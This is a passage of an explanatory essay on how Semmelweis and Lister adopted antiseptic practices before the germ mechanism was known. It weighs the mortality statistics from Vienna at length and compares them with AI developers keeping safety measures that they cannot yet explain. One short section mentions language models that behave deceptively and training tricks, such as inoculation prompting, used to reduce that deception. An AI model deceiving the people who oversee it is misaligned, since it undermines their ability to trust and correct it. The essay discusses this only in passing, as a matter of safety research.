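# Semmelweis, Lister and AI safety: adopting protective practices before knowing why they work

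## What happened in Vienna and Glasgow, and why is it compared with AI safety?

Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865) was a Hungarian physician who, in 1847, made the doctors and students of a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, a form of bleach. Deaths from childbed fever, a bacterial infection that follows childbirth, then fell steeply. Joseph Lister (1827–1912) was an English surgeon who, from 1865, dressed wounds at the Glasgow Royal Infirmary with carbolic acid, a chemical from coal tar, and reported that injuries which usually festered could heal cleanly. Both men introduced these practices years before anyone had established which organisms were killing their patients. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position today, because they cannot fully explain many of the measures that seem to make their systems safer.

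### Two infections and three theories

Childbed (puerperal) fever is an infection that starts in the birth canal and womb, which delivery leaves raw. It causes fever and abdominal pain, and may spread to the abdominal lining and the blood. *Bacteriological research and ‘puerperal’ fever* (2025) estimates that it caused a quarter to half a million deaths in England and Wales over the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Maternity hospitals made matters worse through regular internal examinations, unsterilised tools and crowded wards, as *Pioneering Hand Hygiene* (2024) explains.

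Surgeons faced a similar problem. A broken bone usually healed if the skin was intact, but a compound fracture, in which the skin is torn open, was likely to become infected, and the surgeon often had to amputate. According to *Joseph Lister (1827-1912)* by Michaleas, Laios and colleagues (2022), hospitals did not wash surgeons' coats, staff rarely cleaned the instruments, and doctors thought pus was a natural part of healing. A modern doctor would see the same problem in both wards, because delivery leaves a wound in the womb.

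Doctors of the time had three theories to choose from, and many of them mixed the first two.

Miasma theory held that disease comes from bad air given off by decay, crowding or the weather. It fitted much of what doctors saw. Childbed fever clustered in crowded hospitals, and in Vienna it was worse in winter. Viennese doctors also blamed wider influences from the atmosphere, the heavens and the earth. On this view, foul hospital air made wounds fester. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* recounts that Florence Nightingale, the English nursing reformer, thought that infection acted through the air and that nobody had proved contagion existed.

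Contagion theory is the view that a disease passes from person to person through contact or carried matter, whether or not living germs are involved. Its supporters looked for a route, such as a midwife's hands, a doctor's coat, or a sponge that nurses used on one patient after another. The theory could not easily explain why some people met the sick and stayed well, or why quarantine failed to stop some outbreaks. Some doctors therefore adopted a compromise called "contingent contagionism", which held that a disease might be contagious in impure air but harmless in clean air.

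The theories of miasma and contagion did not have to be right to be useful. *When filth became dangerous* (2025), a history of Swedish provincial doctors, describes how the doctors treated miasma and contagion as physical substances and used both ideas to decide when and where to clean. Hospitals were using chlorine against miasma before Semmelweis used it for handwashing.

Germ theory is the view that living microorganisms cause putrefaction (rotting) and infectious disease. It implies that germs enter a wound from outside, multiply and spoil the tissue, so the surgeon should kill them or keep them out. It explains childbed fever as the same process in the womb. The early version was incomplete. Lister and his contemporaries could not tell dangerous microorganisms from harmless ones, and he attributed much of the infection to airborne germs.

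Semmelweis does not fit neatly under any of the three. He blamed "decomposed animal organic material" (the translation given in Sinclair's 1909 *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*). In Vienna this material came mostly from corpses, as invisible particles on the hands of doctors who had come from the autopsy room. But a living patient with a foul discharge could also be a source, even if she did not have childbed fever. That set him apart from the contagionists, who thought the disease passed from one case to the next.

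### From Aberdeen to Paris, 1795 to 1880

The idea that doctors carried childbed fever predates Semmelweis by half a century. Alexander Gordon, a physician in Aberdeen, recorded who had attended each patient during an epidemic there between 1789 and 1792. His 1795 treatise included a table of seventy-seven cases. The disease struck only women whose practitioner or nurse had already been with an infected patient, and Gordon became sure enough of this pattern to predict who would fall ill once he heard which midwife was coming. He admitted that he had carried the infection to many women himself. He advised burning or purifying the bedding, washing, and fumigating one's clothes. He was wrong about the cure, however, and went on bleeding and purging his patients. After he printed the midwives' names, the town turned on him, and he left for the navy the same year.

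In 1843 the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes collected reports of this kind from Britain and America in *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever*. The most striking one comes from Manchester, where a midwife lost a patient to the fever in December 1830 and delivered thirty women over the next month. Sixteen of them caught the disease, and all sixteen died. The charity that employed her had twenty-five other midwives, who delivered about 380 women a month, often in the same streets, and had no cases.

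Holmes declined to argue about how the infection travelled. He thought there was evidence both that the physician carried it in an atmosphere around him and that his hands put matter directly onto absorbing surfaces, but that in most cases nobody could tell which had happened. He still gave eight rules, among them that a physician who attends births should take no active part in autopsies on childbed fever cases. If he is present at one, he should wash thoroughly, change all his clothes and wait at least twenty-four hours before his next delivery. If he has two cases close together in his own practice, and there are no others in the neighbourhood, he would be wise to give up deliveries for a month.

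Some colleagues also objected that many women had the same exposure and stayed well. Holmes answered that children in thin cotton do not always burn to death in front of an open fire, but this is no argument against fireguards. One of his American opponents, the obstetrician Charles Meigs, objected that a gentleman's hands are clean. Holmes later replied with the case of James Simpson of Edinburgh, a gentleman who had handled diseased tissue at two autopsies and whose next four patients developed the fever.

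When Semmelweis took up his post in Vienna in 1846, the suspicion was already in print. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* points out that many doctors in England and Ireland took precautions against contagion, including washing their hands in antiseptic liquid. Semmelweis added a particular source and a large body of numbers. His hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students, who also performed autopsies, worked in one, and midwives, who did not, trained in the other. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and the findings in his body closely resembled those in the dead mothers. Semmelweis introduced the chlorine wash in mid-May but did not publish his book on the subject until 1861.

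Germ theory came from separate work on fermentation, the process that turns sugar into alcohol. The French chemist Louis Pasteur argued in papers of 1857 and 1858 that living organisms cause it, and he later found their germs in air, in water and on surfaces. Lister, then professor of surgery in Glasgow, heard about this from Thomas Anderson, a chemist at the same university, and reasoned that such organisms might also make wounds rot. On 12 August 1865 the infirmary admitted James Greenlees, an eleven-year-old boy with a compound fracture, and Lister dressed the wound with carbolic acid. Semmelweis died in an asylum near Vienna the next day. Lister's first articles appeared in *The Lancet* in the spring of 1867.

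The organisms themselves came later still. In 1878 Robert Koch, a German physician, published experiments on animals that tied particular wound infections to particular bacteria. In March 1879 Pasteur reported germs in the blood and womb of a woman who had died of childbed fever. Two Strasbourg doctors, Victor Feltz and Léon Coze, had found a bacterium in such a patient's blood ten years earlier, as Cavaillon and Legout (2022), in *Louis Pasteur*, note. A fuller account followed in 1880. There Pasteur, in *Extension Of The Germ Theory To The Etiology Of Certain Common Disease*, described an organism that grew in long chains, like tangled strings of pearls. Bacteriologists now call it streptococcus. (The English translation dates what looks like the same first case to March 1878, so the year is a little uncertain.)

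Even this did not end the argument. In May 1879 Hervieux, the doctor who had let Pasteur into his ward to take samples, asked the Paris Academy of Medicine how a microbe that Pasteur had found in ordinary water could be the cause. Every new mother drinks water or washes in it, and most stay well. Hervieux preferred to blame crowding.

### Mechanism and outcome evidence

A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause or a measure produces its effect. Outcome evidence is evidence that results differ with and without a measure, whatever the explanation. Suppose a home internet router keeps losing its connection, and the owner finds that restarting it nearly always helps, while leaving it alone seldom does. That is outcome evidence, and it is a good reason to restart the router. An engineer who knows that the router's memory fills up, and that a restart empties it, knows the mechanism. She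 can also tell when a restart won't help, such as when the cable in the street has been cut.

Gordon and Pasteur both made predictions about individual women, but they used different kinds of knowledge. Gordon needed only the name of the midwife. In June 1879, Pasteur took a sample from a woman who had been through a dangerous operation during delivery, and nothing grew in his flask. Two days later, knowing nothing more about her, he announced that she would recover. The hospital replied that she was doing extremely well and would go home the next day. One success is little proof, but Pasteur's method could in principle identify a patient who was safe even though her midwife was dangerous. It could also be used to test a sponge or a basin of water, which Gordon's table could not.

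### Where AI comes in

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. Training is the process of adjusting the billions of numbers inside the program. Developers first run the model on an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further on examples of good answers, or with a score that rewards some kinds of behaviour over others. The rules by which the finished model acts come from this training rather than from an engineer writing them down, and they take the form of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code.

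Two fields of research start from this difficulty. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and can explain some of that behaviour but far from all of it.

AI developers are compared with Semmelweis because they also adopt protective measures that they cannot fully explain. They change something about the training or add a safeguard, test the model with and without it, and keep the change if the bad behaviour becomes rarer. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is requested, so that it does not become a general habit. This seems odd, as washing with bleach must have seemed to Viennese students. If Semmelweis was right to insist on handwashing before anyone had seen a streptococcus,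 then perhaps developers are right to act on their test results before interpretability research can explain them.

### Semmelweis and Lister as different precedents

The popular version of the history needs correcting before anyone draws a lesson for AI from it. In that version, Semmelweis had the proof but no theory, and Lister arrived twenty years later with the theory that vindicated him.

Semmelweis did have a theory of what caused the deaths, and he used it to choose his remedy. Chlorine removed the smell of the corpse, so he supposed that it also removed the particles he blamed. Other doctors disputed this cause. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* (Carter, 1985) finds no evidence that even Joseph Skoda and Karl Rokitansky, two eminent Viennese professors who backed him, ever accepted his account of it. But his results were strong. Deaths in the doctors'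 clinic fell from about 11 per cent of the women admitted to 2 per cent, according to a recalculation in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022).

Lister's case was nearly the reverse of Semmelweis's, with a prominent theory but little data. *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery* (Worboys, 2013) describes how Lister's first article opens with a column and a half on the principle that germs in the air make wounds putrefy, before it turns to a patient. Readers also put the theory first. By December 1867 the Boston surgeon George Derby was telling colleagues, in *Carbolic Acid in Surgery*, that the treatment rested directly on Pasteur's research. Lister's four articles on fractures covered only eleven patients, some of whom did badly, and he had no comparison group. A reader today would want statistics, but Worboys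 thinks Lister judged his audience correctly, since surgeons in the 1860s found a well-told case more persuasive than statistics from a few dissimilar patients.

A sceptic of Semmelweis therefore had to find another explanation for why so many fewer women had died, while a sceptic of Lister could grant that his theory was attractive and ask to see more patients.

AI developers can end up in either position. A team may find that an odd change to training sharply reduces deception across thousands of tests, while colleagues doubt the team's explanation of why. That team can fairly cite Semmelweis. Another team may use a theory of how models learn to design a new safeguard, then try it on a handful of examples. Its precedent is Lister in 1867. Citing Semmelweis would imply that the team has evidence as strong as his mortality figures, which it does not have.

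## How strong was Semmelweis's evidence for handwashing?

In the 1840s about a third of all births in Vienna took place at the General Hospital, which charged the mothers nothing and in return used them to teach students. Its maternity department had two clinics, and the way the hospital divided patients between them unintentionally gave Semmelweis something close to an experiment.

### Two clinics and one timetable

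In his 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever*, Semmelweis described how patients were assigned to the two clinics. Women who arrived between four o'clock on Monday afternoon and four o'clock on Tuesday afternoon went to the first clinic, and those who arrived in the next twenty-four hours went to the second. The clinics kept alternating, except that the first took everyone from Friday afternoon to Sunday afternoon, so it admitted patients on four days a week and the second on three. Few women can choose the day labour starts, so the timetable assigned them almost at random. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) call this quasi-randomisation in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. The historian Irvine Loudon describes it as an accidental controlled trial in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death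 in childbirth*.

When the second clinic opened in 1833, both clinics trained doctors and midwives. Noakes, Borresen and colleagues (2007), in *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*, found no difference in mortality between them up to 1840. In October 1840 an imperial decree sent all the student doctors to the first clinic and all the student midwives to the second. Over the next six years, 1,989 of 20,042 women died in the first clinic (9.9 per cent) and 691 of 17,791 in the second (3.9 per cent). The yearly figures in Semmelweis's table add up to these totals, although he printed the second clinic's average as 3.38 per cent, which looks like a misprint for 3.88.

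The division of staff may not account for the whole gap in death rates between the two clinics. The decree that divided the staff came only in October 1840, but the rates for the whole year were already far apart, at 9.2 per cent and 2.7 per cent.

### The explanations he ruled out

In *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, the supplement to their 2022 paper, Stang, Standl and Poole list the rival explanations that Semmelweis discussed. These explanations range from a cold corridor between the labour room and the ward to the shame women felt when men examined them.

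Semmelweis could test some of the proposed explanations for the deaths directly. A priest on his way to a dying woman would pass through the first clinic with an attendant ringing a bell, and some people thought the sound frightened other patients into illness. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to stop using the bell, but the deaths continued. Women in the first clinic gave birth on their backs and women in the second on their sides, so he had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides too. He had little faith that this would help and did it only to make the two clinics alike, and deaths stayed high.

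The usual explanation was the atmosphere. Scholl (2012) points out in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* that this could not be ruled out just because the two clinics shared the same air and weather. Textbooks of the time allowed that a bad atmosphere might do harm only where local conditions helped it, and the first clinic might have had such conditions. Semmelweis therefore listed the lowest and highest death rates for each month of the year between 1841 and 1847. In January, for example, the rate had ranged from 3.2 to 20.8 per cent. Since every month had been good in some years and bad in others, he concluded that the time of year was not the cause.

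This was one of his weaker arguments. Stang and colleagues found a clear seasonal pattern in the first clinic, where mortality at its mid-December peak was about twice the summer low. Semmelweis gave a better reply elsewhere in his book, where he explained that more students attended in winter and that they practised operations on corpses just before the four o'clock ward round. In summer the heat made them wait until the evening, after the round.

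Semmelweis devoted ten tables to arguing that crowding did not explain the deaths, though later editors mostly cut them as repetitive. January 1846 was the fullest month, with 336 births and a death rate of 13.4 per cent, yet 24 less busy months had higher death rates. Scholl compares this with the method of "concomitant variation" that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had described in 1843, in which an investigator checks whether two things rise and fall together. Failing to find such a link is weaker evidence than finding one, because crowding might do harm only above some threshold. Semmelweis was also probably wrong that there was no link. His early figures left out many women whom the clinic had moved elsewhere when they fell ill. When Stang and colleagues looked at periods without such transfers, they found that months with more patients did tend to have higher death rates.

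The hospital had also run its own tests, which Wieger, a Strasbourg doctor who had worked alongside Semmelweis, described in *Prophylactic measures employed at the Vienna General Hospital* (1849). Fresh linen, whitewash and fumigation made no difference. The two clinics then exchanged wards, and the high death rate moved with the first clinic. This would be excellent evidence, because it separates the effect of the building from that of the staff. But Wieger also dated the division of students to 1836 and mentioned a year with 600 deaths in the first clinic, although the highest yearly total Semmelweis gave was 518. His account of the exchange may be true, but it is weak evidence on its own.

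### Kolletschka and the cadaverous particles

In March 1847, Semmelweis learned that Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died of a wound he received during an autopsy. Kolletschka had suffered inflammation of the veins and lymph vessels, and of the membranes around the lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. Semmelweis had seen this combination in the bodies of hundreds of mothers, and in those of newborn babies who had died in the same clinic.

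He reasoned that if the disease was the same, the cause was the same too. He thought a clean cut would not have killed Kolletschka, so the cause must have been matter from the corpse on the blade. Doctors and students handled corpses and then examined women in labour, so he concluded that their fingers were introducing the same matter, which he called "cadaverous particles". This is an argument by analogy, and two patients can look alike after death for different reasons. But it made sense of several things that had puzzled him.

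Semmelweis was puzzled that women whose early labour dragged on nearly always died in the first clinic, while a slow labour was harmless in the second. He estimated that a woman who spent three days in this stage in the first clinic underwent at least thirty internal examinations. He was also puzzled that women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital seldom fell ill. The students had no reason to examine these women, who had already given birth when they arrived. We would expect both patterns if each examination carried a risk. However, he never tabulated the street births separately, so we have only his word for the second pattern.

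The midwives' clinic also fitted, since its students did not attend autopsies.

Semmelweis judged a wash by whether it removed the smell of corpses from doctors' hands, and soap did not. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an 1852 summary of his work, reports that he settled on chloride of lime after a long series of trials, and that students also had to scrub with a nail brush. He began with a chlorine solution called *chlorina liquida* and later switched to chloride of lime because it was cheaper. According to figures that Stang and colleagues quote in their supplement, washing in it for five minutes leaves about one in 300,000 of the bacteria that hands have picked up, fewer than remain after the alcohol rub that European laboratories use as their standard.

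### The fall before the washing began

Stang and colleagues recalculated the first clinic's mortality from the monthly records.

| Period | Conditions in the first clinic | Deaths | Women | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Frequent autopsies, no chlorine | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
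| May 1847 | Chlorine from mid-month | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Autopsies and chlorine | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

The drop to 4.9 per cent came months before anyone washed in chlorine, so chlorine washing cannot explain it. Semmelweis attributed it to a change of staff. In October 1846 he had to give his post as assistant back to his predecessor, Franz Breit, who seldom went to the morgue that winter, and the students followed Breit's example. Semmelweis returned on 20 March 1847 and resumed dissecting corpses in the morning before he examined the women in labour. In April nearly one woman in five died. He later wrote that he had caused early deaths among his patients, and that only God knew how many.

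Drug safety specialists look for the same pattern when they suspect that a medicine causes a side effect. They stop the medicine to see whether the symptom goes away (de-challenge), then restart it to see whether the symptom returns (re-challenge). In Vienna, the staff changes removed the suspected cause and then restored it. The timing fits well. In November 1846, when Breit had only just taken over, the death rate was still high, at 10.8 per cent. It halved in December, when, according to Semmelweis, visits to the morgue became rare. The rate fell even though winter was normally the worst time of year.

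From January to March 1847, before chlorine washing began, 27 of 928 women died, or 2.9 per cent. In the first seven full months of washing, from June to December, 3.0 per cent died. A sceptic could fairly say that the clinic had done just as well without washing. On Semmelweis's theory, however, the two rates should be similar, because doctors who avoid corpses have no matter from them on their hands to wash off.

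The episode is limited as evidence. The staff also kept examinations to a minimum that winter, so women had less contact with hands, whether clean or dirty. Semmelweis worked out the explanation afterwards, and the withdrawal and return happened only once.

An error in one of Semmelweis's tables made his evidence look weaker than it was. The table gave 912 births for February 1847 instead of 312. Lynøe and colleagues show that correcting this raises mortality for January to May from 5.6 to 7.8 per cent, so the later fall to 3.0 per cent was much larger than it had appeared.

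### The second clinic as a comparison

Comparing the years before chlorine washing with the years after it relies on a historical control, an earlier period in which other things, such as epidemics, may also have been different. The second clinic helps rule out such differences, because most outside influences would have reached both clinics and only the first introduced chlorine washing.

Statisticians call the calculation difference-in-differences. It takes the gap between the two clinics before the change and subtracts the gap afterwards.

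| | First clinic | Second clinic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 to 1846 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.92%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.88%) | 6.04 points |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.27%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.34%) | −0.07 points |

The mortality gap between the clinics changed by 6.04 + 0.07 = 6.11 percentage points, which would mean about 217 lives saved among the 3,556 women of 1848. Comparing mortality in the first clinic alone before and after handwashing gives a larger effect, of nearly nine points. But mortality in the second clinic also fell, by about two and a half points, and washing in the first clinic is unlikely to have caused that.

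The method assumes that the gap would have stayed roughly the same if nobody had washed their hands. In the six years before handwashing began, the gap ranged from 3.0 points (1843) to 8.6 (1846), so the figure of six is approximate, but it never came close to zero in those years.

The year 1848 was also unusual because revolution reached Vienna in March, and Noakes and colleagues note that the hospital suspended clinical teaching. No women died in the first clinic that month, but with the students away there were also fewer contaminated hands. The last seven months of 1847 predate this disruption. The first clinic's death rate in that period was 3.0 per cent, against 1.0 per cent in the second clinic for the whole of 1847. On these figures the gap falls from six points to about two, and the estimated effect shrinks to about four. This comparison is cruder because the periods don't match,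 but it gives some idea of the range.

Loudon rightly thought that nearly 43,000 births in the two clinics between 1840 and 1846 were enough to exclude chance as the reason for the difference between them. But the size of the benefit from handwashing is less certain than the number of births suggests. One infected patient or one careless student could cause a dozen deaths, so bad months came in runs and the births were not independent pieces of evidence. Two statistical analyses found a real benefit but could not estimate its size precisely. Becky Griffiths, in the statistics magazine *Significance*, allowed for these runs and for the season and estimated that washing cut mortality by 77 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 21 to 93 per cent. Pierre La Rochelle and Anne-Sophie Julien used a different model in the James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing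 on maternal mortality* (2013) and estimated a fall of 8.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1.

### Transfers, other causes of death and fearful patients

When an outbreak was at its worst, the first clinic moved sick women to other wards of the General Hospital, and those who died there did not count as maternity deaths. In May 1841 the clinic admitted 255 women, transferred 60 to 80 of them by Semmelweis's estimate, and recorded two deaths. Semmelweis reported that the transfers stopped in June 1847. If so, the earlier death counts are too low, and mortality fell by more than the records show. If the transfers secretly continued, they could in principle have produced the recorded fall. But Stang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because the clinic would have had to hide another 360 deaths in 1848, eight times as many as it recorded, to bring mortality back to the 1846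 level.

Semmelweis also counted deaths from all causes. Childbed fever accounted for 92 per cent of them in the one two-year period for which he gave figures. Other causes could explain the whole fall in mortality only if they had killed about eight women in every hundred before the handwashing began and almost none afterwards. There is no sign of such a change, and attributing the fall to other causes would be an odd objection anyway, since the total number of deaths fell.

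The possibility that healthier women were better at avoiding the first clinic is harder to dismiss. The clinic had a terrible reputation, and Semmelweis reported that women tried to arrive on days when the second clinic was admitting patients. He thought the first clinic's patients were in noticeably poorer health, but he did not record their condition on admission, so nobody can now correct for it. Noakes and colleagues doubt that the problem was serious, because a woman could hardly put off labour for a day or two. But the hospital also admitted women before labour, so she might have come in early.

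Healthy women avoiding the first clinic could account for part of the gap in mortality between the clinics. It does much less to explain why the gap closed, because these women would have had to stop avoiding the clinic suddenly in June 1847, before its record had improved. It also would not explain the rise in mortality in April, when the timetable was the same as in March.

Seasonal variation probably does not explain the fall in mortality. The washing period ran for twenty-one months and included two full summers and two full winters. Mortality differed about twofold between summer and winter, but fell more than fivefold between the first and last rows of the mortality table. Most of the gap in newborn mortality between the two clinics also closed. From 1841 to 1846, the first clinic lost 7.6 per cent of newborns and the second lost 3.8 per cent. In 1848, the figures were 4.2 and 3.2 per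 cent.

### The rise after 1823

Semmelweis also looked at the hospital's earlier death rates. For the first thirty-nine years after the maternity department opened in 1784, the typical yearly rate was 0.8 per cent. In 1823 teachers in Vienna began using autopsies to train medical students, and that year the rate jumped to 7.5 per cent. It fluctuated but remained high, and reached 12.1 per cent for the two clinics together in 1842.

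Noakes and colleagues compared these figures with those of the Dublin Maternity Hospital, where obstetricians did not go from autopsies to the labour ward. Mortality at the two hospitals was the same until 1822, after which Vienna's rose well above Dublin's. A general change in the disease is unlikely to have affected one hospital so much more than the other.

The hospital also changed professors in 1823, the year it introduced autopsies. Johann Klein replaced Lucas Boër that January. Boër believed that childbed fever could spread from patient to patient and that cleanliness helped to prevent it. He refused to use corpses for teaching, so he taught students on a mechanical model of a mother. Klein rejected the idea that the disease was contagious. Because both changes happened in the same year, the yearly figures cannot be used to separate their effects. Mortality had already reached 5.0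 per cent in 1819, before either change.

### The setbacks of late 1847

If corpses were the only source of the particles, one thorough wash on the way into the labour room should be enough. Under the original rule, according to Sinclair, doctors and students washed in chlorinated lime as they came in and then used only soap and water between patients.

Mortality rose to 4.6 per cent in September, and Semmelweis blamed students who had neglected to wash. The staff kept a chart of which student and midwife had attended each woman. According to Wieger, they used it to trace the careless ones and dismissed some of them.

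Negligence could not explain the deaths in October. The doctors began their rounds by examining a woman with a foul-smelling, discharging cancer of the womb, then washed with soap, as the rule allowed, and went on to the others. Of the twelve women then giving birth, eleven died. The first clinic's total for the month was also eleven deaths, so if both numbers are right, no one else there died.

Semmelweis concluded that living patients could also be a source of decaying particles, and he extended the rule to require washing in chlorine after every examination that might soil the hands. In November a woman came in with a diseased, discharging knee, and nearly everyone in her room died. Her womb was healthy, so he thought the examiners' hands could not have picked up anything dangerous from her. He decided that the knee had filled the air with decaying particles, and he isolated such patients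 from then on.

A theory that changes whenever patients die unexpectedly deserves some suspicion. In this case the change led to new rules, and mortality then fell from 3.0 per cent to 1.3 per cent in 1848, though the suspension of teaching may have contributed. Mortality rose again in early 1849, reaching 4.9 per cent in March, when Semmelweis's appointment ended.

Semmelweis maintained that no other change at the clinic could explain even part of the improvement. But by 1848 the clinic was also tracing careless students and isolating patients with discharging wounds. His figures are therefore evidence for all these measures together, of which handwashing was the largest part.

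### Did he know why it worked?

Semmelweis believed he had proved that washing saved lives and that cadaverous particles had been killing the women. Scholl argues that the mortality figures support the first claim better than the second. He imagines that chlorinated lime cures childbed fever and that the doctors' fingers carried small doses of it to the patients. Deaths would then have fallen after washing just as they did, even though the particles played no part.

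Deaths fell in the winter of 1846–47 without any chlorine, which is evidence against this particular story. Scholl's wider point still holds, since outcome evidence can show that contaminated hands are dangerous without showing what is on them. The mortality figures would have been the same whether the hands carried dead matter or living bacteria from a corpse.

Semmelweis tried to fill the gap in his evidence with animal experiments. In 1849 he introduced pus and other infected fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits that had recently given birth. Lynøe and colleagues report that seven of them showed changes like those in the dead women. He first used a brush but switched to a syringe in case the bristles were making wounds. The change was sensible because he needed to show that the material could enter the body without a wound.

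The experiments were otherwise poor. He used different fluids without any system, and there is no record of untreated rabbits for comparison. He also used large amounts, although his theory was about traces too small to see. His opponent Friedrich Scanzoni objected, reasonably in Scholl's view, that it was no surprise if such rough treatment made an animal ill. Ernst Brücke, a professor in Vienna, continued the work in 1850 with ambiguous results and concluded that only more trials on the wards could settle the question. The experiments made the mechanism a little more plausible but did not establish it.

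Modern bacteriology supports much of what Semmelweis claimed. Hands carried the infection, soap did not remove enough of it, and both corpses and living patients were sources. He was also right that childbed fever was not limited to new mothers, and that Kolletschka had died of essentially the same disease.

Semmelweis wrongly thought that the hands carried dead, decaying matter, which passed into the blood and made it disintegrate. The real cause was usually living bacteria, which multiply, so even an invisible trace could kill. He was also mistaken in believing that babies could catch the disease only from the mother's blood, through the placenta. A newborn can also pick up an infection from the people who handle it.

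The error also led him to judge by smell whether hands were clean. Chlorine happened to destroy both the smell and the bacteria. But streptococci have no noticeable odour, so a doctor whose hands had never been near a corpse could pass Semmelweis's test and still infect a patient.

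## Did the missing mechanism cause the rejection of Semmelweis?

Doctors of the 1840s and 1850s rejected Semmelweis's explanation of childbed fever far more firmly than they rejected washing hands with chlorine. He could not show how invisible matter on a hand killed a healthy woman, and some critics held this against him. But most of their objections did not depend on what he said about the mechanism. Critics outside Vienna had seen only part of his evidence, and he went beyond what that evidence could show by insisting that every case of the disease had the same cause.

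### What doctors outside Vienna could read

The first report came from Ferdinand von Hebra, a supporter of Semmelweis who edited a Viennese medical journal. In December 1847 Hebra announced the discovery and asked the directors of maternity hospitals to send in results that confirmed or contradicted it. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, point out that he did not print the clinic's full figures. He compared a death rate of 18 per cent before handwashing with 2.45 per cent after it. The 18 per cent came from April and May 1847, two very bad months. The rate had been far lower the winter before, so a colleague with access to the clinic's books could see that Hebra had chosen a baseline that made the improvement look larger. His second article, in April 1848, compared the discovery with Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine but gave no new data. Kadar and Croft know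 of no reply to either article.

Lynøe and colleagues also blame the first report for much of the hostility, but they think Hebra published it too early. Because of the autumn outbreaks, the death rate for the last seven months of 1847 was 3.04 per cent. If he had waited, he could have reported the 1848 rate of 1.27 per cent. They add that the misprinted birth total for February 1847 made the earlier death rate look like only 5.6 per cent, so Johann Klein, the clinic's professor, could call the fall natural variation.

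The dates don't fit this account very well. Hebra's article came out in the last of those seven months and gave a different figure. According to *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, the misprint first appeared in Semmelweis's 1861 book, where another table has the right number. Klein had the clinic's records in 1847 and had left his chair by 1856, so the misprint is very unlikely to have misled him, though it may have misled readers of the book.

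The 1848 results were also in print well before 1861. Wieger published the first clinic's yearly death rates for 1840 to 1848 in a Strasbourg journal in April 1849. He complained there that the Paris journal *L'Union médicale* had run the story under the heading "Dubious Anecdotes".

But Wieger's readers still lacked the best evidence. His table left out the second clinic, so they could not see that the gap between the two clinics had closed. He also had no monthly figures for 1847, and guessed that 26 women had died in the last seven months of that year, when the true number was 56. His readers therefore could not see that deaths had fallen while the staff avoided the morgue and risen when they went back. He offered only a historical control, with seven bad years followed by a mixed one and a good one.

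### Was the fall a coincidence?

In 1850 the editors of the *Gazette médicale de Paris* reviewed Wieger's article and rejected its conclusion. They accepted that deaths had fallen remarkably after the washing began, but argued that something else might have caused the fall, since epidemics of childbed fever were known to come and go unpredictably. Kadar and Croft, who translated the editorial, think this doubt about the cause was the main objection to Semmelweis in Europe.

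Many doctors blamed epidemics on a "genius epidemicus", a general influence that favoured a disease at certain times. Wieger had tried to forestall this explanation by joking that the genius had chosen precisely June 1847 to leave a clinic where it had always reigned. The editors answered that it had not left, because 45 women still died in 1848. They said it had also been absent before, since the midwives' clinic had once lost only 32 women in a year when the doctors' clinic lost 600. They asked how a mere difference in the number of autopsies could produce such a gap when midwives handled some corpses too.

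The editors were right to ask for more, given what Wieger had printed. He was also partly to blame for their argument about the midwives, because his figure of 600 was too high. But deaths fell by more than the editors acknowledged. The first clinic lost 45 women in 1848. At its average death rate for 1840 to 1846, it would have lost about 377, and the rate had not been below 6 per cent in any of those seven years.

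Klein raised the same objection inside the hospital, according to documents that the historian Erna Lesky found in the Austrian archives. In late 1847 the objection was reasonable. The clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent in 1841 alone, and it had been as low in the winter before handwashing began as it was in the months after. A year later Klein had less excuse, because he could compare the two clinics month by month and the gap between them had disappeared.

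Some of Semmelweis's sympathisers were just as careful. Heinrich Schwartz, a young doctor visiting from Kiel, wrote home that one could certainly say "post hoc" (after this) but did not yet dare to say "propter hoc" (because of this).

Doctors in 1850 had no way to calculate how large a fall chance alone could produce. Lynøe and colleagues believe that doctors who understood randomisation would have found it difficult to dismiss the results as a fluctuation. That is probably true, but the argument from the two clinics does not need modern statistics. A second column in Wieger's table would have supplied much of the evidence for it.

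Semmelweis seems to have taken the objection seriously. Kadar and Croft argue that he began his rabbit experiments in 1849 to answer it, by showing directly that decaying matter could produce the disease, and that this is why he was experimenting when he could have been publishing. Scholl thinks he was trying to establish the mechanism.

### Too little matter to kill

Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, heard the news through Gustav Michaelis, the professor of obstetrics in Kiel. Sinclair records that Michaelis sent Levy a translated letter from Vienna in 1848. Levy replied in a Danish journal the same year, but Semmelweis did not find out about the article until 1858.

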